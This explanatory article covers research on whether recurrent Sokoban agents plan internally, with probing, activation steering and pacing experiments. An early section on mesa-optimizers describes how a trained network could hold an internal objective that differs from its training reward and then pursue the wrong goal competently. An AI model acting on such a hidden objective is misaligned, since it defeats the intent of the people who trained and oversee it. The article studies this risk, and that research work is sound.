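# Internal planning in agents trained on procedurally generated environments

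## What counts as planning inside a trained network?

A neural network plans internally when it computes future actions and uses the result to help choose its current action. Programmers have long written planning procedures into game-playing software. Since around 2019, researchers have studied whether planning can also arise in networks trained only to act well, without a programmer building it in, and whether training on many different situations makes this more likely.

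Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a grid puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled room. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The game is a popular test of foresight because one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

### Policies, models and levels

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers this arithmetic uses. The intermediate results for a particular input are called activations, and if the network holds a plan, the plan must be somewhere among them.

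An agent's policy maps its observations to actions. In Sokoban, the input is a picture of the board and the output is a probability for each move, perhaps 90% for "up" with the rest spread over the other directions. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) defines the policy over the whole history of observations, not just the latest one, which matters for networks with memory.

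Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that actions that lead to more reward than expected become more probable. The Sokoban agents of Guez and colleagues, for example, earn 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box they push onto a target. They lose 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

A model-based agent also has a model that predicts which state follows from which action, and a procedure that uses the model to try out moves before making them. The game-playing system MuZero learns its model from experience and uses it in Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores a tree of possible future moves, concentrating on the promising branches. Model-free reinforcement learning leaves out both parts and trains the policy by reward alone. "Model-free" describes only how the agent was built, so the network could in principle still have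 learned some equivalent of both parts during training.

A recurrent network carries activations from one step to the next, so it can continue a computation it began earlier. If the same board appears twice in a row, a feedforward network gives the same output both times, while a recurrent one may give different outputs. The best-studied Sokoban agents use a recurrent design by Guez and colleagues called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which also makes several internal passes over the board before each move.

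In a procedurally generated environment, a program produces the levels, usually with some randomness. The standard training set for Sokoban holds 900,000 such levels, each with its own arrangement of walls and four boxes. An agent could memorize a winning sequence of button presses for a game with one fixed map, but memorization does not work on freshly generated levels. The training distribution is the set of situations an agent meets in training, together with how often each occurs. Two training runs that use the same mazes therefore have different distributions if one presents the hard mazes twice as often.

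### Heuristics or future moves

We can't tell how a network chooses its actions just from seeing it play well on unfamiliar levels. It may rely on many heuristics, which are rules that pick an action from features of the present situation without working out future moves. One useful heuristic is "never push a box into an empty corner".

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a knight fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once. A player can find the fork by calculating that the opponent will save one piece and lose the other. A network could also learn to play the same move by recognizing what forks look like on the board, without calculating the reply. The paper also cites earlier findings that networks of this general type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, which gives some initial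 support to the idea that the network relies on such heuristics.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that varied training might push a network from heuristics towards computing future moves. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score well on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. The definition depends on a system's internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer ran a search. The paper calls a trained network that runs such a search a mesa-optimizer.

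They asked out of concern for safety, because the objective inside the network need not match the reward that trained it. They imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. It might have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, since both goals would earn the same reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would navigate competently to the wrong place.

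The argument about variety treats training as a budget. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the space of candidate policies. Training has *P* bits to spend, and the environment consists of *N* instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Let *x* be the number of bits of search that the trained network performs by itself whenever it meets an instance, and *f(x)* the number of training bits needed to give it that ability. Whatever remains of the budget goes into tuning fixed responses, and training has to divide it among all *N* instances. The best choice of *x* is then

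$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right)$$

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second does not, because the network searches again on every instance. Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 1,000 bits and that *x* bits of search use up *x*² bits of training. With 10 instances, the best *x* is 5, and each instance gets 97.5 bits from tuning and 5 from search. With 40 instances, the best *x* is 20, and each instance gets more from search than from tuning, 20 bits compared with 15.

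Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important is that every instance needs a completely different policy. Sokoban levels don't fit this assumption, because the rule about corners holds in all of them. Where levels share such rules, a heuristic learned on one level also helps on the next, and the *N* that matters may be far smaller than the number of levels. Another assumption is that training can find a search procedure if one would improve performance. But training proceeds by small improvements, and a search procedure may not help until most of it is in place, a problem they discuss as reachability.

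Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument for planning that does not depend on varied training levels. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for finding a path through a maze has a shorter description than the list of turns for one long maze. With enough pressure towards simplicity, a network could therefore learn to solve mazes in general from a single maze. If this effect is the stronger one, the number of training levels would be the wrong basis for predicting planning. They also expected recurrence to favour internal search, because it gives the network more time and lets it store intermediate results, and a penalty on computing time to favour heuristics.

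*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) predicted that learned search would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the day. It also predicted that such search would be hard to recognise, partly because there was no precise general definition of an optimizer. There was no known case to test these predictions on at the time. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) presented a Sokoban network as an actual mesa-optimizer, though whether it is one depends a good deal on how the term is defined.

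### Rival definitions

Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by what an agent does. Textbook definitions usually require explicit deliberation with a model, and they asked what one should then make of a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Refusing to call it a planner because its insides look wrong seemed unhelpful to them. They proposed three properties that an agent equipped with planning should show:

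- It generalises to new situations in an environment with an enormous number of possible layouts, because it can work out an answer for each layout instead of having stored one.
- It learns from relatively little data, because the rules of a game are easier to learn than the value of every position.
- It does better with extra thinking time, above all where mistakes are irreversible.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, object that other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. They based this definition on existing usage in classical AI, neuroscience and reinforcement learning, but dropped the requirement that the agent consult an explicit model of the world. The agent must still predict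 consequences, by whatever method. The definition covers planning at the moment of decision and excludes the use of a model during training to improve a policy, which is also called planning.

The evaluation condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the network to predict the consequences of actions. To do this, the network needs some form of transition model, meaning whatever in the network encodes how an action changes the state of the environment.

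In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define plans, the causal representation of plans, and search separately. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model *m*, which reads the network's activations, passes tests of prediction and causality. Given the present activations and a situation that may arise later, such as a box standing on a certain square, *m* must predict accurately enough the action the agent will take there. Changing the activations must also change the agent's later actions in the way *m* indicates. Search requires generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value.

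The separation is useful because a network can have a plan without search. For example, a network might always draw the shortest line from each box to the nearest target and then follow it. Its plan is readable and drives its moves, so it passes both tests of Taufeeque and colleagues. But it never checks whether the line leads to a dead end, so it fails the evaluation condition of Bush and colleagues, and it does not search. A network that holds one plan at a time, detects a problem and repairs the faulty stretch is harder to classify. It seems to evaluate its plan, but whether it also searches depends on whether a plan and its later replacement count as competitors. Much of the disagreement over the Sokoban network is about this question.

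Work on chess introduced a weaker notion, look-ahead, which means computing future moves or their consequences and using them to choose the present move, even if the network considers only one line of play. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead for the chess network they studied but say they did not test for search, which would mean comparing several lines. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires both search and an explicitly represented objective, so evidence of look-ahead alone is not evidence of a mesa-optimizer.

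### What each kind of evidence can show

A researcher may claim, from weakest to strongest, that an agent behaves as if it were planning, that its activations contain a readable plan, that this plan drives its actions, or that the network compares alternative plans. The first three claims could all be true of a network that has a single plan and never compares it with another.

Behaviour is the easiest evidence of planning to collect, but it has the most rival explanations. An agent can solve new levels using heuristics that happen to be general. The effect of extra thinking time is stronger evidence. To measure it, experimenters insert thinking steps, which are time steps in which the agent sees the same observation again and its actions have no effect. If the agent then solves more levels, the improvement comes from the extra computation, because the agent has received no new information.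 However, that computation might only extract better features of the current board, as a deeper network would, without representing any future moves.

Finding a readable plan usually takes a linear probe, a method that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced for studying what the layers of a network hold. The experimenter first picks a piece of information to look for. Bush and colleagues ask, for each square of the Sokoban board, in which direction the agent will next push a box off that square, with "never" as a fifth possible answer. They record the activations *g* while the agent plays and label them afterwards with what in fact happened. The probe learns one list of weights *w*ₖ for each answer *k* and computes a score

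$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. The network itself stays unchanged throughout.

The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful one could compute the plan itself. For example, if an agent is in a corridor with a single exit, anyone who sees the map can predict its next ten moves, and a powerful enough probe could do the same from activations that only describe the map. A linear probe has little capacity to do this, and two controls help to rule it out. Bush and colleagues train the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board, and Jenner and colleagues train theirs on a copy of the chess network with random weights. If the probe does far better on the trained network's activations than on either substitute, training has put the information there in an accessible form.

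A probe can still mislead, whether it fails or succeeds. When it fails, the network may hold the information in a nonlinear form, or the experimenter may have looked for the wrong thing. In Sokoban, probes for "the action in *n* steps' time" did poorly on the same network in which probes for what would later happen at each square did well. When a probe succeeds, the network may not be using the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the method's shortcomings for language models, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, still urge caution about what the mere presence of information proves. A probe also gives weight to any activation that correlates with its target. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the earlier Sokoban probes had mixed activations that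 carry the plan with others that only correlate with it.

To find out whether a plan drives action, the experimenter has to change it. The simplest intervention uses the probe's own weights. Adding *w*ₖ to the activations at a square raises the score for answer *k* there, so that a square which read "push up" now reads "push right". If the agent then pushes right when the box gets there, the representation mattered. The 2024 Sokoban work of Taufeeque and colleagues uses a more exact version, which makes the smallest change to activations *h* that lifts the score on a probe direction *p* to a chosen level *α*:

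$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

They also set the scores of the competing directions to zero. The strength of an edit needs tuning, because a weak one may do nothing and a strong one can make the agent act at random. To avoid mistaking disruption for steering, Bush and colleagues repeat their interventions with random directions of similar size and count only the cases in which the agent completes the level by the route they chose.

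It also matters which action the edit concerns. Every policy must represent its next move somewhere just before the output, and changing that representation will change the move whether or not the agent plans. In the later Sokoban work, the highest intervention scores, close to 100%, came from editing parts of the network that encode only the next action. An intervention supports a claim about planning when it edits the representation of steps well beyond the next one.

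Activation patching tests which parts of a network's activations affect its output, without using a probe. The experimenter takes a position, say a chess puzzle that the network solves, and makes a "corrupted" copy with one small difference, such as an added pawn. The network processes both, then processes the original again with one part of its activations replaced by the corresponding part from the corrupted run. If the right move becomes much less probable, that part held information about the original position that the output depended on. Repeating this for each part shows where the important information is.

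The map's meaning depends on the choice of corruption. A drastic change alters nearly everything, so it doesn't isolate any particular location. Jenner and colleagues wanted changes that matter only to a player who looks ahead, so they generated many small ones and kept those that changed the strong network's preferred move but barely affected a weaker network. This makes shallow heuristics a less likely explanation but does not rule them out. Patching also shows that a location matters without showing what it encodes, so they combined it with probes and with experiments that block the flow of information between chosen squares.

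Causal evidence of either kind applies only to the positions tested. A network may look ahead in difficult positions and rely on heuristics in the rest. It may also compute the right line and then play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead in a chess network.

To show that a network compares alternatives, an experimenter would also have to find at least two candidate plans in the activations, find something that works as a value for each, and show that changing the values changes which plan the network follows. Successive readouts in which one route replaces another suggest comparison, but gradual repair of a single plan could look the same. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues probed the Sokoban network for the values of plans, found none, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search. Their low confidence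 was reasonable because a probe can miss a value stored in an unexpected form.

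## How did the Sokoban agents behave as if they were planning?

In Sokoban, the player walks up, down, left or right, one square at a time. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player solves the level by getting every box onto a target.

A push can also do permanent harm away from corners. A box against a long wall can only slide along it, so it is lost unless there is a target beside that wall. Moving a box to a suitable target too early can also block the only corridor through which another box has to pass. Checking one box and its surroundings is enough to detect the corner mistake but not the blocked corridor.

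Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves levels of every size efficiently. But the levels in these experiments are small. Taufeeque and colleagues used A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the shortest solutions, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level. The trained networks get far less computation before each move.

### How a program makes and sorts the levels

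Most of the experiments use Boxoban, a public collection of levels that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released as *boxoban levels*. Each level is a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer squares are always walls, so play takes place on the inner 8 by 8 grid.

The level generator comes from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Racanière, Weber and colleagues, 2017). It starts with solid wall and carves out a room by a random walk of 30 steps. At each step, the walk picks a new random direction with probability 0.35 and clears some of the squares next to its path. The generator then places the targets and the player at random, puts a box on every target, and plays the game backwards, with the player pulling boxes instead of pushing them. Every level it makes has a solution, because the pulls in reverse order are legal pushes.

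The backward play explores up to a million positions, and the program keeps the one with the highest score:

$$\text{RoomScore} = \text{BoxSwaps} \times \sum_i \text{BoxDisplacement}_i$$

BoxSwaps counts how often the player switched from pulling one box to pulling another. BoxDisplacement is the distance of box *i* from its original target in horizontal and vertical steps. If the player switched boxes 5 times and the four boxes ended up a total of 14 steps from their original targets, the position scores 70. A position with a box or the player on a target scores zero. The formula favours levels in which the player has to alternate between boxes, although Racanière and colleagues say it does not guarantee difficulty.

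Levels taken straight from this generator form the "unfiltered" set. Guez and colleagues built two harder sets from levels that their own agents failed to solve. For the medium set, they trained a small network, DRC(1,1), and cleared its memory before every move. It solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept those it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained the larger DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%, then collected 3,332 further medium levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts.

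The "medium" levels are ones that were not solved by a network with one internal pass per move and no way to continue its computation on the next move. If computation over time helps anywhere, it should help on these levels, and the experimenters measured most of the effects of extra thinking time on them.

### The network and its reward

DRC(3,3) keeps the shape of the board throughout most of its computation. Two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position, first turn the picture into a grid with 32 numbers for each square. Three recurrent layers then process this grid. Each has its own memory, also with 32 numbers per square, and updates it as follows:

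$$c' = f \odot c + i \odot u, \qquad h' = o \odot \tanh(c')$$

Here *c* is the old memory, *c'* the new memory, *u* the proposed new content and *h'* the layer's output. The gates *f*, *i* and *o* are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every update, and ⊙ multiplies the grids entry by entry. The memory stays as it was where *f* is close to 1 and *i* is close to 0, and new content replaces it where *f* is close to 0 and *i* is close to 1.

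The filters in these layers cover 3 by 3 squares, so one update brings in information only from neighbouring squares. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and the output of the top layer feeds back into the bottom layer on the next pass. If *F* stands for one run through the three layers, *s* for all their memories and outputs, and *x* for the encoded picture, then

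$$s_t = F(F(F(s_{t-1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)$$

The network performs nine layer updates per move, enough for information to travel about nine squares. A shortcut also summarises each layer's output over the whole board and sends the summary to every square. After the last pass, a small ordinary network turns the grid into probabilities for the four moves and an estimate of future reward. The training algorithm uses this estimate to check whether an action turned out better than expected. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has 1.29 million weights.

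No part of this design lists possible moves or simulates their results, though its convolutional filters suit Sokoban well because a push changes only neighbouring squares.

The reward scheme also comes from Racanière and colleagues. They rewarded the agent for each box it pushed onto a target as well as for finishing the level, because random moves would almost never solve a level. The penalty for pushing a box off its target stops an agent from earning points forever by moving one box on and off. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. Guez and colleagues say they followed this scheme but give the step penalty as 0.01, while Taufeeque and colleagues use 0.1.

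The difference matters for any behaviour that wastes time. Six idle steps lose the agent 0.6 points under one figure and 0.06 under the other. But both groups also multiplied future reward by 0.97 for every step of delay, so six idle steps reduce the value of all later reward by about 17%. Waiting therefore substantially lowered the return in both versions, and training should have removed it unless it brought some benefit.

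### New levels and more boxes

Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on unfiltered levels and tested it on levels that had not appeared in training. It solved 80% of them after 20 million training steps and 99% after a billion. Taufeeque and colleagues found the training hard to reproduce but reached nearly the same result, 99.2% after a billion steps and 99.3% after two billion. Their network also solved 76.6% of the medium levels, although it had trained only on unfiltered ones.

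Guez and colleagues then tested their agents, which had trained only on levels with four boxes, on boards of the same size with seven. DRC(3,3) solved 3.5% fewer levels, so what it had learned did not depend on there being exactly four boxes. The small DRC(1,1) solved 18.5% fewer. For comparison, Guez and colleagues cite a 34% drop for the agent of Racanière and colleagues, which uses an explicit model of the game to simulate what will happen.

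### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues made trained networks pause for up to ten thinking steps at the start of a level. Across five networks tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, the pauses raised the share solved by about 5%, although training had not included them. An ordinary recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a net gain of 4.7% with six thinking steps, and a slight decline beyond 16. With six extra steps, their network solved 6.9% of the medium levels that it had previously failed, and failed 2.2% that it had previously solved. It finished another 19% of levels with a higher reward than before and 5% with a lower one, while half of all levels had the same result. A reliable search would rarely do worse with more time. The losses suggest that the network's computation can also move away from a good answer,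 perhaps because its input seldom stayed unchanged for so long in training.

Most of the benefit of a forced pause appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps, and it grew a little until about 200 million. After that, it persisted on hard levels but slowly faded on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learned better heuristics for when to think on medium levels, so a forced pause would help less. The network may also have become faster at solving them.

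Extra thinking time mainly keeps the network from pushing boxes too early. Taufeeque and colleagues examined levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed with none. Without thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. With six, it placed the first three boxes later and the last one sooner. In one of these levels, the network without thinking steps moved a box and then, on the way to a second box's target, blocked the path of a third. After six thinking steps, it dealt with the second box first and left room for the others.

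Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions, but the number of thinking steps bore little relation to the number of positions A* had to examine. A level with a long solution can be easy for A* if it has few plausible wrong moves. If the network searched as A* does, it should have needed the most thinking steps on the levels where A* examined the most positions. The weak relation is evidence against that kind of search, but a search with different heuristics could also produce it.

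### Pacing

Even when it isn't forced to pause, the agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. Each loop lowers its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, counting overlapping ones as one, and most began within the first five steps. They proposed that the agent, which has no action for standing still, walks in circles to gain computing time.

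They tested this explanation by giving the network six thinking steps at the start, which eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. They also held the agent still just before a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of the levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, the median length of a whole solution on the unfiltered training levels, so standing still could largely replace the loops. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account by the same group, reported that 82% of cycles disappeared when the network received thinking steps of matching length.

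In a further test, Taufeeque and colleagues used linear probes to predict from the network's activations where it would push the boxes. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted pushes that were correct with the share of actual pushes the probe found. They compared each step in a cycle with the same step in another episode, when the agent was not pacing. On hard levels, the probe scored 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% elsewhere. Its score then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. So the plan, as far as the probe could read it, was poor when the agent began pacing and improved faster while it paced. The ranges overlap, and some loops probably did not serve to improve the plan.

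The agent might also pace because its plan changes after it starts moving. Taufeeque and colleagues built a small level with one box and two equally good routes. Their agent took three steps right, came back and went left. A change of plan would explain this loop without assuming that the agent had learned to wait by pacing. It would also explain why thinking steps remove loops, since an agent that has already settled on a plan has no reason to turn back.

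Retraining the network gives better evidence that waiting itself helps the agents enough to outweigh the lost reward. Taufeeque and colleagues added a "do nothing" action and trained new versions for 800 million steps. The penalty for a move was always 0.1, while the penalty for doing nothing was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, with three runs for each value. When the penalty for doing nothing was smaller, the agents stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent in cycles or standing still remained roughly the same, so pauses had replaced cycles. Standing still never changes the board and always reduces reward, so these agents must have gained something from the extra time.

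The evidence is imperfect. The share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60% across these networks, and the total waiting time also fell slightly. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded loops that occurred after the last box was in place. They say the agent also circles until time runs out once a level has become unsolvable, which is unrelated to preparing a solution. They call most of the early cycles deliberate, but a probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle did poorly, so the network may not represent pacing separately. Training could have made it delay pushes while its plan was unsettled, which would produce loops.

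Ordinary early moves that do no harm can also give an agent time to finish a computation that it could not complete at once. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents that carry their memory from move to move but make only one pass through the network per move. They used probes for the agent's future movements to compare a two-layer network with a four-layer one. The four-layer network's plan was more complete at first, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves and performed almost equally well.

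### What heuristics could still explain

Bush and colleagues asked whether this behaviour might be "merely a result of complex learned heuristics". The high score on unfiltered levels does little to rule that out, because the small network that Guez and colleagues used as a filter solved about 95% of such levels with its memory cleared before every move. It chose each move from the current picture in a single pass and could not carry a plan from one move to the next. Success with seven boxes is also ambiguous, because a good rule about one box's position relative to walls, targets and its neighbours can apply to any number of boxes.

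Thinking steps and pacing are harder to explain by simple rules, but a heuristic can also take time to compute. Suppose the network marks every square from which a box can no longer reach any target, working outwards from the targets by about one square per update. After only a few updates, the marks would be incomplete, and the agent would sometimes push a box onto one of these squares. Extra time would help it avoid this mistake, especially on levels with long routes, so training could teach it to delay its first push. The network would then have a more accurate description of the current board, but it would still hold no sequence of future actions.

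The agent's failures also leave open whether it was planning. In one medium level, Taufeeque and colleagues watched the agent put a box on a target, push it off to make room for a second box, and then swap them back, repeatedly. Both boxes needed a target, but the agent kept choosing the same one for both. A player who compared complete solutions would notice the conflict. An agent might miss it if it followed separate rules for each box, or if it planned a route for each box without checking the routes against each other. Such failures are rare, and the network usually handles boxes that get in each other's way. A map of dead squares and a set of planned routes can lead to the same moves, so telling them apart requires looking at the activations.

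## Does the Sokoban network hold a plan that drives its moves?

Bush and colleagues looked for planned routes inside a DRC(3,3). They had trained the network for 250 million steps on unfiltered levels, and it solves 97.3% of unseen levels. Their version of the game omits the outer wall. Instead of an image, the network receives a code for each of the 64 inner squares that indicates which of seven possible contents the square has, such as a wall, an empty target or a box on a target.

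### Two questions about every square

For each square, they asked the earlier question about box pushes and also asked from which direction the agent will next step onto the square. The answer to each question is either one of the four directions or "never".

Suppose a box has a target two squares to its right and the agent pushes it straight there. Before the first push, the correct answer to the box question is "right" for the square under the box and for the square next to it, and "never" for the target. After the first push, the answer for the box's old square changes to "never".

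Bush and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each question and layer. Each probe uses the 32 numbers that the layer stores for a square to choose among five possible answers. It has 160 weights, 32 for each answer, and applies the same weights at every square. They trained each probe on 3,000 episodes and tested it on another 1,000.

On most squares, no box will be pushed again, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The overall score is therefore the average of separate F1 scores for the five possible answers, weighted equally. On this measure, the box probes scored 87%, 93% and 87% in the three layers, and the agent probes scored 80%, 86% and 85%. Probes of the same kind that were given only the content of the square scored 25% for boxes and 23% for the agent.

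The probe's predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to particular targets. The probe makes a separate prediction for each square, so the connections must come from the activations, not the probe. Some arrows are wrong, more often for the agent's own path than for the boxes, but later steps correct nearly all of these mistakes.

The map shows where things will move but not when. If arrows lead away from two boxes, it doesn't show which box the agent will push first. This helps explain why probes did so badly at predicting the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead. Bush and colleagues tried this for one to ten steps ahead, using probes that read a whole layer and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the small ones. These larger probes barely beat probes that read the board.

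They also tested probes for the direction in which the agent leaves a square, or in which a box arrives, and these did somewhat worse. This fits the rules of the game, since the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it. Probes that predicted only whether the agent or a box would move at a given square scored only slightly higher than probes that also predicted the direction, so the activations encode direction as well as which squares the agent will use.

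### Could the probe work out the routes itself?

The comparison with the raw board is weaker than the gap in scores suggests. A probe given only the content of one square has to make the same prediction for every empty square, so a probe with almost any information about the surroundings would score higher. When Bush and colleagues gave the probes blocks of 3 by 3 squares, the score for boxes rose from 25% to 52% on the raw board and reached 94% or 95% on the network's activations. With blocks of up to 7 by 7, which cover most of the board, scores on the activations still rose little compared with those on the raw board. But a linear probe cannot trace a path around walls even when its input includes all of them, so any network that had done some useful processing of the board would have an advantage in this comparison.

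A better argument rests on the small probe's limits. Predicting whether a box will cross an empty square in the middle of the board requires knowing where the boxes, walls and targets are. The probe only adds up the 32 numbers at that square, using fixed weights. The network must therefore have already brought the relevant information to the square and combined it.

Even if probe scores are high, the network might still have combined it into something other than a plan. The 32 numbers could, for example, encode how far the nearest target lies in each direction, and a linear probe could predict the next push fairly well from those distances.

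### The map improves while the agent waits

Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes. This gave the network 15 internal passes over an unchanged board, and they read the map after each pass. The scores for both questions rose over the 15 passes in all three layers.

The score compares the map with the agent's later moves, which may be wrong, so it would also rise if the network settled firmly on a route that could not solve the level. But the earlier finding that the same kind of pause lets the agent solve more levels suggests that the routes also get better.

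Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar rise in their own DRC(3,3). They also found that the unbroken chains of arrows starting at the boxes grew longer during the thinking steps. If the network were only working out which squares are dead, there would be no obvious reason for these chains to grow, so this result counts against the simplest heuristic explanation of why waiting helps.

### When the map appears in training

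If the agent uses the map to plan, the map should appear in training at about the time the agent starts to benefit from extra thinking steps. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The correct answers for the probes depend on the agent's behaviour, which changes during training, so they collected new episodes and trained new probes for each copy. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy could solve only if it had five thinking steps before acting.

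The two measures rose together, and waiting reliably helped the agent only once the probes could decode the map fairly well. Most of the map formed early, though the probes decoded it slightly better from the fully trained network than from the 50-million-step checkpoint. This timing roughly matches the results of Taufeeque and colleagues, whose network gained most of its benefit from waiting within the first 70 million steps.

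This correlation is weak evidence of causation, because nearly everything about an agent improves early in training. Early probe scores are also hard to interpret. They measure how well the activations predict the agent's future behaviour, and an agent that still moves erratically is hard to predict from any activations. A low early score may therefore reflect erratic play as much as a missing map.

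Bush and colleagues also made a second comparison, which is less affected by this problem. For each copy, they measured how much the map improved between the first and the fifteenth pass of a pause. Copies whose map improved more also solved more additional levels after waiting. Because each copy is compared with itself, a generally unpredictable agent distorts the result less. But better-trained copies could still do well on both measures for some unrelated reason.

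### Steering the agent on handmade levels

To test whether the map drives the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues built levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, it takes the short one. In the first type of level, all boxes and targets lie in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by two paths. In the second, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target along two routes. They designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotating and reflecting it, for 200 per type. The network can respond differently to a rotated level, but each set of 200 contains only 25 distinct designs.

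The edits used the probe's weights, as described earlier. At every step, the experimenters added the direction for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also edited a single square, adding the direction that starts the long route, until the agent had entered that square or pushed the box off it. The network had to supply the rest of the long route by itself.

The table gives the share of levels the agent solved by the long route after edits in each layer. The random columns show the control, which used directions from untrained probes.

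| Edited layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions did surprisingly well on the agent's path, with average success rates near 30%. Their results also varied widely, with standard deviations between 33 and 38 percentage points across five random probes. Given those averages and spreads, at least one random probe in each layer must have sent the agent the long way in most of the levels. This is probably because any strong disturbance on the squares of the short path can make the agent avoid them, which leaves only the long path. So part of the success on the agent's path may come from disruption.

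Bush and colleagues also tried leaving the short route alone and adding only the direction that starts the long one. Success fell for both types of level, but much further for the agent's path than for the box route. They suggest that the agent chooses its path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", while the box routes depend more on the arrows themselves. The box routes in the third layer therefore give the clearest result in the table. Edits from the trained probe worked in 80.6% of cases there, compared with 4.1% for random edits, a difference too large for random disruption to explain.

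In the examples shown, the whole map changed along with the behaviour. Four steps into the level, the probe decoded a connected plan for the long route, including squares that nobody had edited to favour that route.

### Rescuing the agent from a trap

A further experiment tested whether edits could make the agent play better. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at its far end. A second target lies in the entrance, with a second box next to it. If the agent pushes the second box onto the second target, it blocks the corridor and can never reach the first box. The agent blocked the corridor in all 200 levels when it had no thinking time, and avoided doing so in the vast majority when it had enough.

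Bush and colleagues then edited the map instead of giving the agent thinking time. One edit marked the entrance square as one the agent would later step onto to enter the corridor. Another marked the nearer box to be pushed out of the way. Both edits could make the agent solve levels that it otherwise always failed.

The edit to the entrance square is the most direct test of planning. It marked a step that the agent can take only after dealing with the nearer box, yet it changed what the agent did with that box. Editing a mere copy of the next move could not have this effect. The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, marking the agent's later step worked very well, while marking the push did no better than random directions. In the third layer, marking the push worked much better than marking the step. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between its planned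 steps in or just after the second layer, which is plausible but based on only this one set of levels.

### The same test on hard levels

Bush and colleagues tested their interventions on handmade levels with two clear routes, where steering the network is easy because either route leads to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues object that most such levels need no long-term planning, and they ran their own tests on the hard Boxoban set. Their objection doesn't apply to Bush and colleagues' probe scores, which come from ordinary unfiltered levels.

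Taufeeque and colleagues used nearly the same two questions about each square. Their box probe had an F1 score of 86.4%, and it could read at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. That is far ahead for a game where the median solution of an unfiltered level takes 30 steps, though the probe gives only a move's place and direction, not its time. The 90% figure also counts only moves that happened, whereas the F1 score falls when the probe predicts pushes that never happen. Moves 50 steps ahead also occur only in long episodes, and by the end of a long level the last box may have only one way left to go.

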